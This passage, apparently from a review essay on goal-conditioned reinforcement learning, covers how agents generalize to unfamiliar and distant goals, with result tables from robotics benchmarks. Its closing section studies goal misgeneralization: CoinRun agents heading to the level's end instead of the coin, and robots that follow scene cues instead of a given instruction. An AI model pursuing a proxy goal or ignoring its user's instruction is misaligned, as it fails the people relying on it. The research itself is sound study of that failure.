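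The theorem is useful as a guide to design. Weighting the actions reduces ε₂, and relabeling increases the amount of data. According to another theorem in the paper, spreading the training weight evenly over all state-goal pairs minimizes the worst possible shift. The extended method, GOAT, approximates this by training five value networks and giving more weight to pairs on which they disagree, since disagreement is a sign of scarce data. The state and goal in these pairs tended to be far apart. Reweighting can't help with pairs that never occur in the data, because there are no examples to weight.

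### Twenty-six robot tasks

Yang and colleagues then ran tests on a simulated robot arm and a simulated hand. Nine tasks stay within the region covered by the recordings and 17 go outside it. In one group of tasks, for example, all the recordings show a box on the right side of the table, and the test goals are on the left. The results table shows the average success rate, in percent, as components are added one at a time to plain imitation.

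| Method | 9 tasks inside | 17 tasks outside |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |
| + hindsight relabeling (GCSL) | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| + weights that grow with the advantage | 88.5 | 53.1 |
| + reduced weight for weaker actions (WGCSL) | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| + five value networks and uncertainty weights (GOAT) | 90.3 | 67.9 |
| + value training that penalizes overestimates more | 91.2 | 70.9 |

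Pessimistic Q-learning scored 68.7% inside the training range and 46.5% outside it. Raising the pessimism of another such method beyond its best setting increased success from 68.5% to 69.9% inside the range but reduced it from 43.1% to 39.4% outside. The last row of the table shows that mild pessimism can help when used only to improve the ranking of recorded actions.

Success inside the training region did not reliably predict success outside it. Selecting the best actions more strictly barely changed success inside the region but raised success outside it by nine points. Giving extra weight to nearby relabeled goals raised success inside from 88.1% to 88.4% but lowered success outside from 62.1% to 59.5%.

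Success rates vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The best version of GOAT moved the gripper to targets on the side it had not practised 99.9% of the time, but it slid a puck to targets farther away than those in the recorded data only 25% of the time, compared with 77% for nearer ones. Reaching left probably works the same way as reaching right, whereas sliding a puck farther requires a harder hit.

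New starting positions account for part of the drop. In four of the 17 outside tasks, the goal is in the recorded region and only the object's starting position is new. When the arm pushed a box, success was 96% with a familiar start and goal, 76% with only a new goal, 79% with only a new start, and 76% with both new. The agent had never seen the box outside the region because no recorded trajectory left it. That makes the test harder than the fourth-room test, in which the network had data from the room and lacked only the goals. A defender of the neutral view could fairly say that these agents lacked knowledge of the environment as well as practice.

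### Changing how the goal enters the network

Training constrains a network's output only near the inputs in its data. The point-robot and robot-arm networks used rectified linear units, which make the output piecewise linear. Beyond the data, the outermost linear pieces continue, and the training examples do little to control their slope. A network could therefore fit the first five cells of the corridor and still be wrong about the sixth.

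Some ways of encoding the goal make this worse. A one-hot code gives each goal its own slot in a list, with a 1 in the slot for the current goal and 0 in the others. Training updates change each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if a slot is 0 throughout training, its weights keep their random starting values. When a new goal puts a 1 in that slot, those random values affect the output. A one-hot code also doesn't show which goals are similar.

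In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to encode the object that a simulated arm should grasp. They trained the arm on five objects and tested it on those and three new ones.

| Goal input | Trained objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code with eight slots | 13% | 20% |
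| Picture of the object | 62% | 28% |
| Mask marking the object in the camera's view | 89% | 90% |

The mask is a black image with a white rectangle where the target appears, and it changes as the camera on the arm moves. A new object produces the same kind of rectangle as an old one, so it is hardly a new goal for the policy. The one-hot agent also failed on the objects it had trained on, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the untrained slots hurt its performance.

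The masks in this table came from the simulator, which tracks the position of every object. When an object detector that works from a text description drew the masks instead, success on a new object was 82% when the object was alone and 67% when two other objects were present. Much of the generalization to new objects therefore comes from the detector, which was trained to find objects on a large collection of public data. Training the policy on the detector's masks gave only 21% success, even on the objects used in training, because the detector sometimes marked the wrong one.

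Park and colleagues' dual representation describes a goal by its distances from other states. They prove that two observations of the same underlying state get the same representation, provided that no observation could come from two different states, so irrelevant noise in the goal drops out. In three simulated environments with random noise added to the test goals, their agents performed better than agents that received the raw goals.

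A noisy goal is an unfamiliar input, but it still stands for roughly the same place, so this test doesn't show that the agents could reach places beyond the training range. For cell 6 of an extended corridor, the ideal representation would list the distances to cell 6 from every other cell, and an agent with that list would already know the way. But a network has to estimate the representation from goals practised in training, and its estimate for a new place can be wrong.

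### Building the rule into the network

Another approach restricts the network so that only certain ways of extending a rule are possible. Tangri and colleagues did this with rotations. Their agents for pushing and lifting objects learn by contrastive reinforcement learning, with the restriction that

Q(ρs, ρa, ρg) = Q(s, a, g)

where ρ rotates the scene about the vertical axis. The policy's movement also turns with the scene. They prove that the optimal values and policy behave this way whenever the environment's dynamics and rewards are unchanged by rotation. The networks build in eight rotations, in steps of 45 degrees.

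One extrapolation experiment restricted the training goals to one quarter of the workspace and tested on all of it. Three quarters of the test goals were outside the training region, but rotating each of them by 90, 180 or 270 degrees gives a position inside it. On pushing and pick-and-place, rotation-equivariant agents did better than ordinary contrastive agents and varied less between runs.

Both kinds of agent still did worse than when they had practised over the whole workspace. One possible reason is that the arm stands on one side of the table, so turning the scene changes how easily it can reach things. Another is that practising on goals in only one quarter gives the agent narrower experience.

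A designer has to know a symmetry before building it in, while bilinear methods learn more from the data. Hong and colleagues' bilinear value networks split a value into what an action does and where to go. Bilinear transduction, which Netanyahu and colleagues proposed in 2023, splits an input into a familiar example and its difference from that example.

Suppose the training goals lie between 0 and 10 cm along a line, and the new goal is at 14 cm. The method picks a recorded example as an anchor, say the goal at 8 cm, and computes the difference, 6 cm. The network was trained on both the anchor at 8 cm and the difference of 6 cm, for instance between goals at 2 and 8 cm, but never on the two together, because their sum lies outside the training range.

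This is again the problem of filling gaps in a table, this time with a row for each anchor and a column for each difference. If the table has low rank, the known entries determine the missing corner. In a simple case, the entry for anchor a and difference d is the distance the arm must travel, a + d. This is the dot product of (a, 1) and (1, d), so the table has rank 2.

The difference between a new goal and its anchor must also fall within the range seen in training. Practised goals run from 0 to 10, so the differences between them run from −10 to 10. A goal at 25 has no usable anchor, because the closest practised goal, at 10, is 15 away. The method can therefore extend the training range by at most the width of that range on each side.

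### The Bilinear Flow Policy

Earlier robot versions of this idea worked from exact positions instead of camera images and predicted a single action for each situation. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a method that averages the two routes will steer into it. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) combines the bilinear split with flow matching, which starts from random numbers and gradually shifts them until they form one plausible action. The low-rank assumption applies to the direction of that shift. The policy learns by imitating demonstrations, and another network learns which anchors make the actions easiest to predict.

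The supporting theory differs from the bound for weighted imitation in having no term for the gap between training and test goals. In its basic form, the squared error on new combinations is at most

κ² (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

times the training error, provided that the training error is small enough. Here κ measures how well the training data cover the anchors and differences, M is the largest value to predict, and σ is small if some feature of the anchors or differences barely varies. The definitions force κ to be at least 3 and σ to be at most M, so the multiplier is never below 585. A perfect fit to the training data would still mean perfect extrapolation, however, as long as the low-rank assumption is true and the differences are familiar.

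Jung and colleagues tested the policy on five simulated tasks in seven settings, including pushing and stacking cubes and turning a pen in a robot hand. In every setting, the test goals lay outside the training range by at most the width of that range. They also ran two tasks on a real arm, placing a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube. The table shows average success.

| Method | Practised goals, simulated, camera | New goals, simulated, camera | New goals, simulated, exact state | New goals, real arm |
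|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow-matching policy | 91% | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Rotation-equivariant policy | 96% | 42% | 78% | – |
| Bilinear transduction | 96% | 58% | 86% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 79% | 96% | 50% |

The four methods perform similarly on practised goals but differ widely on new ones. The rotation-equivariant policy performed much worse when it had to work from images, perhaps because rotating the scene doesn't simply rotate the image from a tilted camera.

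The real-arm results come from one training run per method. On the mug task, the Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded 51% of the time and bilinear transduction 45%, which is too close to tell which is better. Failures on this task became more common the farther the plate was from the training region. On the pipette task, the difference was larger, with success rates of 50% for the Bilinear Flow Policy and 34% for bilinear transduction.

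One result on the real arm is clearer evidence against the neutral view than any of the averages. The plain policy often failed to pick up the mug or the pipette, even though the object was in its usual place and only the plate or test tube was somewhere new. The same policy completed the whole task 85% of the time with practised goals, so it could grasp the objects. The unfamiliar goal input disrupted even the part of the task that did not depend on the goal, which missing knowledge of the environment can't explain.

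More powerful networks did not close the gap between practised and new goals. In the simulated tasks, replacing the simple network with a Transformer raised success on new goals from 59% to 69% for the Bilinear Flow Policy but lowered it from 30% to 20% for the plain policy. All the trained versions succeeded on 94% to 99% of practised goals.

The plain policy's error on held-out examples with practised goals likewise did not reliably predict how well it would extrapolate, but for the Bilinear Flow Policy this error was a useful predictor. Limiting how a network can extend its rule makes its performance inside the training range more informative about its performance outside it.

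The method needs a compact description of the goal, such as a position or an angle. Jung and colleagues leave goals given as images or sentences to future work.

### What each kind of extrapolation depended on

Agents in these experiments reached goals outside their training range, but each success depended on an assumption linking the new goals to the practised ones.

| New goals that agents reached | Method | Assumption |
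|---|---|---|
| Points farther out, or on the other side of a table | Weighted imitation | The pattern in the best recorded actions continues, and the network happens to continue it |
| New objects to grasp | Masks | A new object looks like an old one once it is a rectangle, and something else can find it |
| Noisy versions of practised goals | Dual representations | The noise doesn't change which state the goal stands for |
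| Other quarters of a workspace | Rotation-equivariant networks | The physics and rewards are the same in every direction |
| Positions up to one range-width outside | Bilinear networks | Anchors and differences combine in a low-rank table |

Weighted imitation is the only method in the table that relies on the network alone to extrapolate, and its success varied from nearly 100% for reaching to 25% for long slides. The other methods gain reliability from a fact supplied by the designer, which data from inside the training range can't fully confirm. For example, a plate bolted down on one side of the tabletop would break the rotation rule, and a wall at 12 cm would break the bilinear rule.

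So the evidence supports neutrality only for goals that the assumption connects to practised ones. For plain networks, those goals lie within the training range or not far beyond it. Designers can extend this class considerably without any new practice, which would be unexpected if competence were shaped only by practice on the training goals.

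## Goals farther away than any practised

A goal can be in a familiar place and still be farther away than any goal the agent has practised reaching. Suppose a robot has practised trips of up to ten metres from every point in a building, and is then sent to a room fifty metres away. Under the neutral view, the robot should get there, because the long trip is made up of short ones it can already make. Under the rival view, it may not, because it has never practised joining them.

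Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the first outcome a precise form. A policy has horizon generalization if acting optimally for every start and goal less than some distance c apart guarantees that it acts optimally for every start and goal. Distance here means travel time, not metres. They link this to a second property, planning invariance. A policy is planning-invariant if it acts the same way towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the way there:

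π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

where w is the waypoint that a planner picks for the trip from s to g. Such a policy gains nothing from a list of waypoints.

### The doubling argument

Suppose an agent in a corridor of 1,000 cells has practised going from every cell to every goal at most two cells away, and it always steps in the right direction. Now it stands in cell 1 and its goal is cell 5, four cells away.

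Cell 3 is on the way and only two cells off. By planning invariance, the agent acts as if cell 3 were the goal and steps right. In cell 2, the goal is three cells away, but cell 4 is on the way and within the practised distance, so the agent steps right again. From cell 3 onwards, the goal itself is within that distance. The agent can therefore reach any goal up to four cells away.

Once the agent can reach goals four cells away, the same reasoning extends its range to eight, because a goal eight cells away has a waypoint four cells away. The range then doubles to 16, and after nine doublings it is 1,024 cells, more than the length of the corridor.

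The argument requires invariance at every distance, which practice on nearby goals does not ensure. Myers and colleagues prove this by constructing policies that are optimal for goals up to some distance away and fail one step beyond it.

Practice must also cover the whole environment. If the agent had practised only in cells 1 to 500, the argument would not apply to cell 501. The theorem therefore covers new combinations of familiar starts and goals, not goals outside the training range. Invariance also helps with long trips only if the planner is sensible and the policy has basic competence. A policy that moves at random is perfectly invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is bad at both short and long trips.

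Real agents make errors, and every doubling adds some. Myers and colleagues model this by supposing that the success rate falls to a fraction η of its previous value each time the distance doubles. They then add up the success rates over all distances, with the practised distance as the unit, and call the total the reach:

reach = 1 + η / (1 − 2η) if η is below 0.5, and infinite otherwise

With η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, barely more than practice alone gives. It becomes infinite at η = 0.5 because each doubling adds twice as much ground as the one before, which makes up for the halved success rate. An agent with infinite reach can still fail most of the time on long trips. On a trip 32 times as long as any practised, an agent succeeds 3% of the time with η = 0.5 and 33% of the time with η = 0.8.

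### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

An ordinary network that estimates distances can contradict itself. It might put cell 3 two steps from cell 1, cell 5 two steps from cell 3, and cell 5 fifty steps from cell 1. A quasimetric network rules this out. Its structure guarantees, whatever its weights, that

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

for all states s, w and g. This is the triangle inequality, and Kaelbling's relaxation step enforced the same condition entry by entry in a table. A quasimetric differs from an ordinary distance in that the trip there and the trip back can have different lengths, as they do when one of them goes over a ledge.

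The inequality leads to planning invariance in a deterministic environment. Suppose w lies on a shortest route from s to g, so that d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g), and suppose an action takes the agent to s′, one step closer to w. Then

d(s′, g) ≤ d(s′, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g) − 1

so the same action also brings the agent one step closer to g. No single step can do better, which means that a best action towards the waypoint is also a best action towards the goal.

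The inequality only limits distances from above, so a network that output zero everywhere would satisfy it. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), a 2023 method, prevents this by pushing random pairs of states apart while keeping consecutive recorded states at most one unit apart, according to *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026). In the corridor, four links of at most one unit each join cells 1 and 5, so the distance between them grows until it reaches four.

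### Tests of short practice and long trips

Myers and colleagues first tested the idea on a small navigation task with a table of distances learned from short trips. An agent that followed the raw distances did worse as goals got farther away. After they repeated the relaxation step until the distances stopped changing, the agent generalized almost perfectly to long trips.

They then replaced the table with networks and trained them by contrastive learning. Networks using the straight-line distance between two embeddings had an η of about 0.5, and a quasimetric network reached about 0.8. Apart from the random policy, the methods that gained least from added waypoints generalized best to distant goals, as the theory predicts.

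Training for a simulated four-legged robot covered trips of up to 10 metres, and no method generalized perfectly to longer ones. But the quasimetric network kept more of its success at longer distances than a standard network did, both in an S-shaped maze and with a humanoid robot. The tests went up to 50 metres.

Deeper networks also help. In the 1,000-layer experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away. The 4-layer network reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units from the start. The 16-layer network had moderate success, and the 64-layer network sometimes reached the farthest goal. This is some evidence for the neutral view, but the farthest goal was only twice the maximum training distance.

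Plain imitation depends much more on the distances in its training data. In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), a policy learned to imitate recorded steps, with the number of remaining steps as an extra input. When its training goals were always the next state, it succeeded on 34% of trials in a two-room navigation task and 35% in a task of pushing a T-shaped block. With training goals up to 50 steps ahead, it succeeded on 100% and 85%. A larger network did not close the gap. Learning which action leads from each state to the next was not enough to reach more distant goals reliably.

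### Why imitation struggles to stitch

An agent that learns from fixed recordings usually has to stitch together parts of different recordings to make a long trip. Suppose one recording goes from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5. Imitation with hindsight relabeling labels each recording only with goals that recording reached, so no training example starts in cell 1 with cell 5 as the goal, and the network's choice of action for that trip is a guess.

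Q-learning can fill the gap if the trainer also draws goals from other recordings. The second recording gives V(3, 5) = 0.9. When the trainer relabels the first recording's step from cell 2 to cell 3 with goal 5, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value then passes back to cell 1 as 0.729, although no recording covers the whole trip. Basic contrastive learning has the same weakness as imitation, because its positive examples come only from futures that occurred.

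An experiment in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) isolates the role of bootstrapping. The policies were trained by plain imitation, with some of the training goals drawn from a model that generates possible future states. These goals made imitation much better at long trips, even in a giant maze, when the model had learned by bootstrapping from its own predictions. They made almost no difference when it had learned only from what followed in each recording.

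### The OGBench stitching tasks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) built *OGBench*, a benchmark of 85 sets of recordings, to test such abilities separately. They point out that stitching is useful even when every recording is perfect, because an agent that has only seen cubes moved one at a time can combine two such moves into a task that nobody recorded. The benchmark also has long tasks: the shortest solution to the longest humanoid maze task takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 50 for an older set of robot-arm tasks that many earlier papers used.

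*Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports that no recording in the stitching mazes covers more than four blocks, while test goals in the giant maze can be up to 30 blocks from the start. It also introduced CompDiffuser, which plans a long trip by joining short pieces. The table gives success rates in percent from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*. GCBC is plain imitation, GCIQL is a form of Q-learning for fixed recordings, and HIQL has one policy that picks waypoints and another that walks to them.

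| Stitching task | GCBC | GCIQL | HIQL | CompDiffuser | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 78 |
| Ant, medium maze | 53 | 25 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| Ant, large maze | 2 | 7 | 64 | 84 | 96 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 77 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 26 | 12 | 75 | 91 | 94 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 4 | 0 | 24 | 74 | 80 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 55 |
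| Ant with ball, open arena | 22 | 13 | 14 | 67 | 83 |
| Ant with ball, medium maze | 4 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

Q-learning's advantage in the corridor did not carry over reliably to these tasks. Q-learning did worse than imitation in the medium ant maze, and both methods failed completely in all the giant mazes. So even when a method can stitch in principle, a network trained with it may not.

*ChronoForest* (Seo and Park, 2026) has the highest scores in the ant mazes, succeeding 99.8% of the time in the medium maze, 99.3% in the large one and 99.5% in the giant one. It grows trees of short path segments from both the start and the goal and looks for places where the trees meet. It relies on learned distances only over short ranges, because they become less reliable as the distance grows.

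### Choosing intermediate goals

CompDiffuser uses a diffusion model, which is related to flow matching, to turn random noise into plausible path segments. It generates overlapping segments together, and a separate controller follows the joined plan. In the giant ant maze, *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) joins nine segments of 160 steps into a plan of 992 steps. The humanoid version joins eleven segments of 336 steps into a plan of 2,416 steps.

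Segments that are sensible on their own may not fit together. If the agent can pass an obstacle on either side, one segment may approach on the left while the next continues on the right, so the joined path runs through the wall. In a simple model with two equally likely sides, segments that start from independent noise agree half the time. Zhang and colleagues instead start neighbouring segments from correlated noise, which raises the chance of agreement to

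1/2 + arcsin(χ) / π

where χ is the correlation. With χ = 0.5, the segments agree two times in three. The change requires no retraining and accounts for the difference between the last two columns of the table.

Hassidof, Morgan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plan First, Diffuse Later* that agreement between neighbours is not enough for a sensible long-distance route. They link recorded states that are a short trip apart into a graph, find the shortest path through it, and use points along that path to guide the diffusion model. With recordings of almost random wandering in a large ant maze, their system succeeded 98.5% of the time. Recordings that cover a maze well can therefore be enough for reaching distant goals, even when none of them shows purposeful travel.

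A low-level policy can also fail when the waypoints are good. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) studied goals that specify only part of the state, such as a position. A humanoid may reach one position in a posture that makes the next hard to reach. To address this, they gave the policy the next two goals instead of one. In several navigation, balance and walking tasks, with an expert planner supplying the waypoints, this generally required less experience than using only the next goal or only the final one.

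This problem also limits the doubling argument, which treats each waypoint as a complete state. If a waypoint w specifies only the robot's position, the fastest way to reach w may be the wrong way to reach the goal g, so a good policy should not be planning-invariant. Using complete states avoids this, but it forces the agent to match details that the user may not care about.

Some methods train a policy to act the same way for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way to it, so the agent doesn't have to plan when it acts. One of them, SAW (2025), teaches the policy to take the same action for a distant goal as a short-range policy would take for a good waypoint in the recorded trip. On OGBench mazes whose recordings are not limited to four blocks, SAW succeeded 73% of the time in the giant ant maze, against 65% for HIQL and 0% for GCIQL, but only 35% of the time in the giant humanoid maze.

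Kilic and colleagues reduce the number of decisions instead. Their policy chooses from a fixed set of skills, each lasting several steps and defined by the change it produces in features such as position. If a skill lasts ten steps, a trip of 1,000 steps takes 100 choices. Choosing among skills improved results for most of the learning methods and tasks they tried.

### Values, policies and data

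In the giant ant maze, tree search almost always succeeds with the same kind of recordings that left GCBC, GCIQL and HIQL at 0%. The recordings therefore contain enough information to cross the maze, and the other methods must fail because of what they learn from them or how they use it. This supports a limited version of the neutral view, since practice on short trips provides the knowledge for long ones. But the policies themselves are far from planning-invariant, because adding a planner makes such a large difference. In the successful systems, the search plans the long route and the controller still makes only short trips.

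The value function is part of the problem. In ordinary Q-learning, the value of a distant goal is computed through a chain of estimates, and errors can pass from one to the next. Jeon and Lee (2026) calculate in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that even if each update spans 64 steps, the value of a goal 2,048 steps away depends on 31 successive estimates. Their method reduces the chain to 5 by repeatedly cutting each recorded route in half, learning the values of the short pieces first, and setting the value of a route to the product of the values of its halves. In a test environment, the error in its long-range values stayed nearly flat as distances grew from 256 to 2,048 steps, while the error of the ordinary method rose quickly.

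Success in a giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18% when Jeon and Lee trained on long pieces of recorded routes before short ones. Halving a recorded route gives only the value of that route, so their method also needs a second update that combines pieces from different recordings. Without this update, average success over ten other tasks fell from 68% to 45%.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* found that training on distant goals harmed policies even when an ideal planner supplied waypoints at a fixed, short distance, so neither a bad plan nor the length of the trip can explain the decline. The harm was severe for imitation and milder for policies that also used learned values.

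The paper's remedy extends SAW by also making the policy copy how strongly the short-range policy reacts to each part of the state. Success at rearranging three cubes rose from 4% to 30%. Success at moving a single cube with two others on the table rose from 18% to 74%, which suggests that the original policy had been reacting to irrelevant cubes.

QRL builds in the triangle inequality, but that does not solve these problems by itself. In a giant maze with a simple point robot, and recordings not limited to four blocks, QRL reached 68% and GCIQL 0%. With the humanoid in a maze of the same size, QRL reached only 1%. It also averaged 1% over the five hardest long tasks that Jeon and Lee tested, while their own method averaged 64% and the best hierarchical method 55%.

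Those tasks are hard for reasons besides distance. The longest cube tasks in OGBench take about 400 steps, far fewer than the humanoid mazes, yet Jeon and Lee's method scored only 37% with four cubes and 5% with eight. A hierarchical method scored 74% and 15%. On another benchmark, where a robot arm had to complete four subtasks in a row, Jeon and Lee's method finished all four in 8% of attempts, and no other method exceeded 3%.

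Randomness also makes distant goals harder to reach. Jeon and Lee's product rule assumes a deterministic environment, and Park and colleagues note that many quasimetric and hierarchical methods do too. When outcomes are partly random, these methods overestimate their chance of reaching a goal, as hindsight experience replay does, and each additional waypoint on the way to a distant goal is another chance to fail.

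## Whether the agent pursues the goal it is given

An agent that misses its goal may be unable to reach it, or it may be competently heading somewhere else. Most experiments on distant and unfamiliar goals report only success rates, which don't distinguish these cases. The neutral view depends on the agent's behaviour following the goal input. If the agent keeps its skill but goes where it usually went in training, changing the input does not change the goal it pursues.

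### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence comes from agents that have no goal input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for every episode. The character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent could still get through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

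Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent earns little reward in a new situation because it acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. In their coin-collecting experiment, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in the training levels, so training did not favour the coin. When 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents pursued it far more reliably.

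It is hard to say exactly what replaced the coin as the goal. In training the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to the moment just before the agent passed through, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

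Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, added the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which they provisionally define as needing only a little further tuning to do it well. In one example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected one penalty after another. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure meets their definition of goal misgeneralization, which concerns behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

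The capability condition is the harder one to check. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, so the agent may have to learn to notice coins before it can pursue them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) partly checks capability by scoring agents on the suspected substitute goal as well as the intended one. A high score on the substitute goal rules out general incompetence.

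### Preferences left behind by training

CoinRun shows an agent pursuing a single wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether a researcher could use an agent's training history to predict what it will pursue in new situations.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through small random mazes, seen as images, and reach an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. They first trained 12 agents, each on one object, for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each red or black object, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They left out blue goals in the second stage because each colour has its own channel in the image, so blue goals would have mirrored the red ones.

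Each test maze held two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. The 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, made 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Nothing in training rewarded any particular choice between two objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

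P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

This scoring rules out many patterns of choice. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1, so it must pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distractor object in the maze. The choices were therefore largely, but not perfectly, consistent with the scores.

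The scores have three main patterns:

- **Shape usually outweighed colour.** Crosses had the strongest pull, and black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects. An agent trained on red diamonds did the reverse.
- **Early values persisted.** An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on red crosses.
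- **Old values blocked new ones.** When both stages had a red goal, the agent came to value red more and the new shape less than it would have without the first stage.

Agents sometimes follow colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent learns to follow seems to depend on the particular shapes, colours and network, so a designer can't assume it will be the intended one.

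### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers, from which it computes how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. If it is the only object, the agent goes to it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−v). The method then simulates training on these 10 numbers. Each stage raises the value of its goal object until v reaches a ceiling, and more of the increase goes to the features that the network learns faster.

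A simplified calculation shows how this produces the patterns. In the fitted model, the ceiling is about 1.43, and the learning speeds are roughly 9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero and features don't affect one another, training on red crosses divides the 1.43 between cross and red in the ratio 9 to 4.5.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
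| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

In the third row, the red cross already has a value of 0.81 when the second stage starts because it is red. Only 0.63 remains to be learned, so crosses end up with less than half the value they have in the first row. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage does not involve it. Reversing the order of the stages produces an agent that values crosses far more than diamonds.

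The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all the agents. Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. Its error was about half that of assuming every outcome was equally likely. A version that considered only the last stage did clearly worse than the full model, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the agents' histories mattered a lot and the order of events only a little. Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once.

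None of these agents received a goal as input. When an agent trained on red crosses meets a blue cross and a red ring, neither choice disobeys an instruction, because nobody has told it which to reach. The experiment shows that training produces orderly preferences that persist through further training, but not that these preferences can override a goal a user supplies.

### When the scene gives the goal away

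A goal-conditioned agent can learn to ignore its goal if it can choose the correct action in training from its other observations. Suppose a robot starts in one of two rooms, each with a left door and a right door. In training, the goal in room 1 is always the left door, and the goal in room 2 is always the right door. The rule "left in room 1, right in room 2" succeeds every time. If a user later asks for the right door in room 1, a robot that learned this rule goes left, although it is able to go right.

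The robot has practised both kinds of goal equally often, so a list of its training goals would not reveal the problem. Adding a hundred more rooms with one goal each would not help, because the shortcut fails only if the robot has to pursue different goals from the same starting point.

| Goals in each room | Best success without reading the goal | What the goal adds |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same door | 100% | 0 bits |
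| One door 90% of the time | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Each door half the time | 50% | 1 bit |

The last column is the information that the goal g carries about the right action a once the agent knows the state s:

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, g)

where H is the uncertainty about the action, measured in bits. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, use this quantity to explain why robots ignore instructions, and they present it as a simple conceptual model. A version of the problem appeared earlier in research on systems that learn a new task from a few examples. As *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains, if a single model can solve all the training tasks at once, the system can ignore the examples that specify the task.

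The case in the middle row is probably common in practice. Using the goal adds only ten points there, and a network that shares its parameters across goals may ignore the goal, just as the network may neglect a rare one.

Hindsight relabeling removes the shortcut only if the agent's behaviour varies. A robot that sometimes goes through each door of room 1 produces relabeled examples of both goals from the same start. If it always goes left, every relabeled goal is on the left.

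Glossop and colleagues created the variety artificially. They asked a vision-language model which other instructions a robot could have followed at points in its recordings, and used a simple policy to generate matching movements. The training data then paired the same view with several instructions and a different action for each. This doubled the success rate in navigation tests in three real environments, without collecting new data.

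### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

The clearest tests of whether a policy ignores its goal use vision-language-action models, which receive the goal as a written instruction. Many of these tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In the Object group, each target object has its own set of surrounding objects, so the layout identifies the task.

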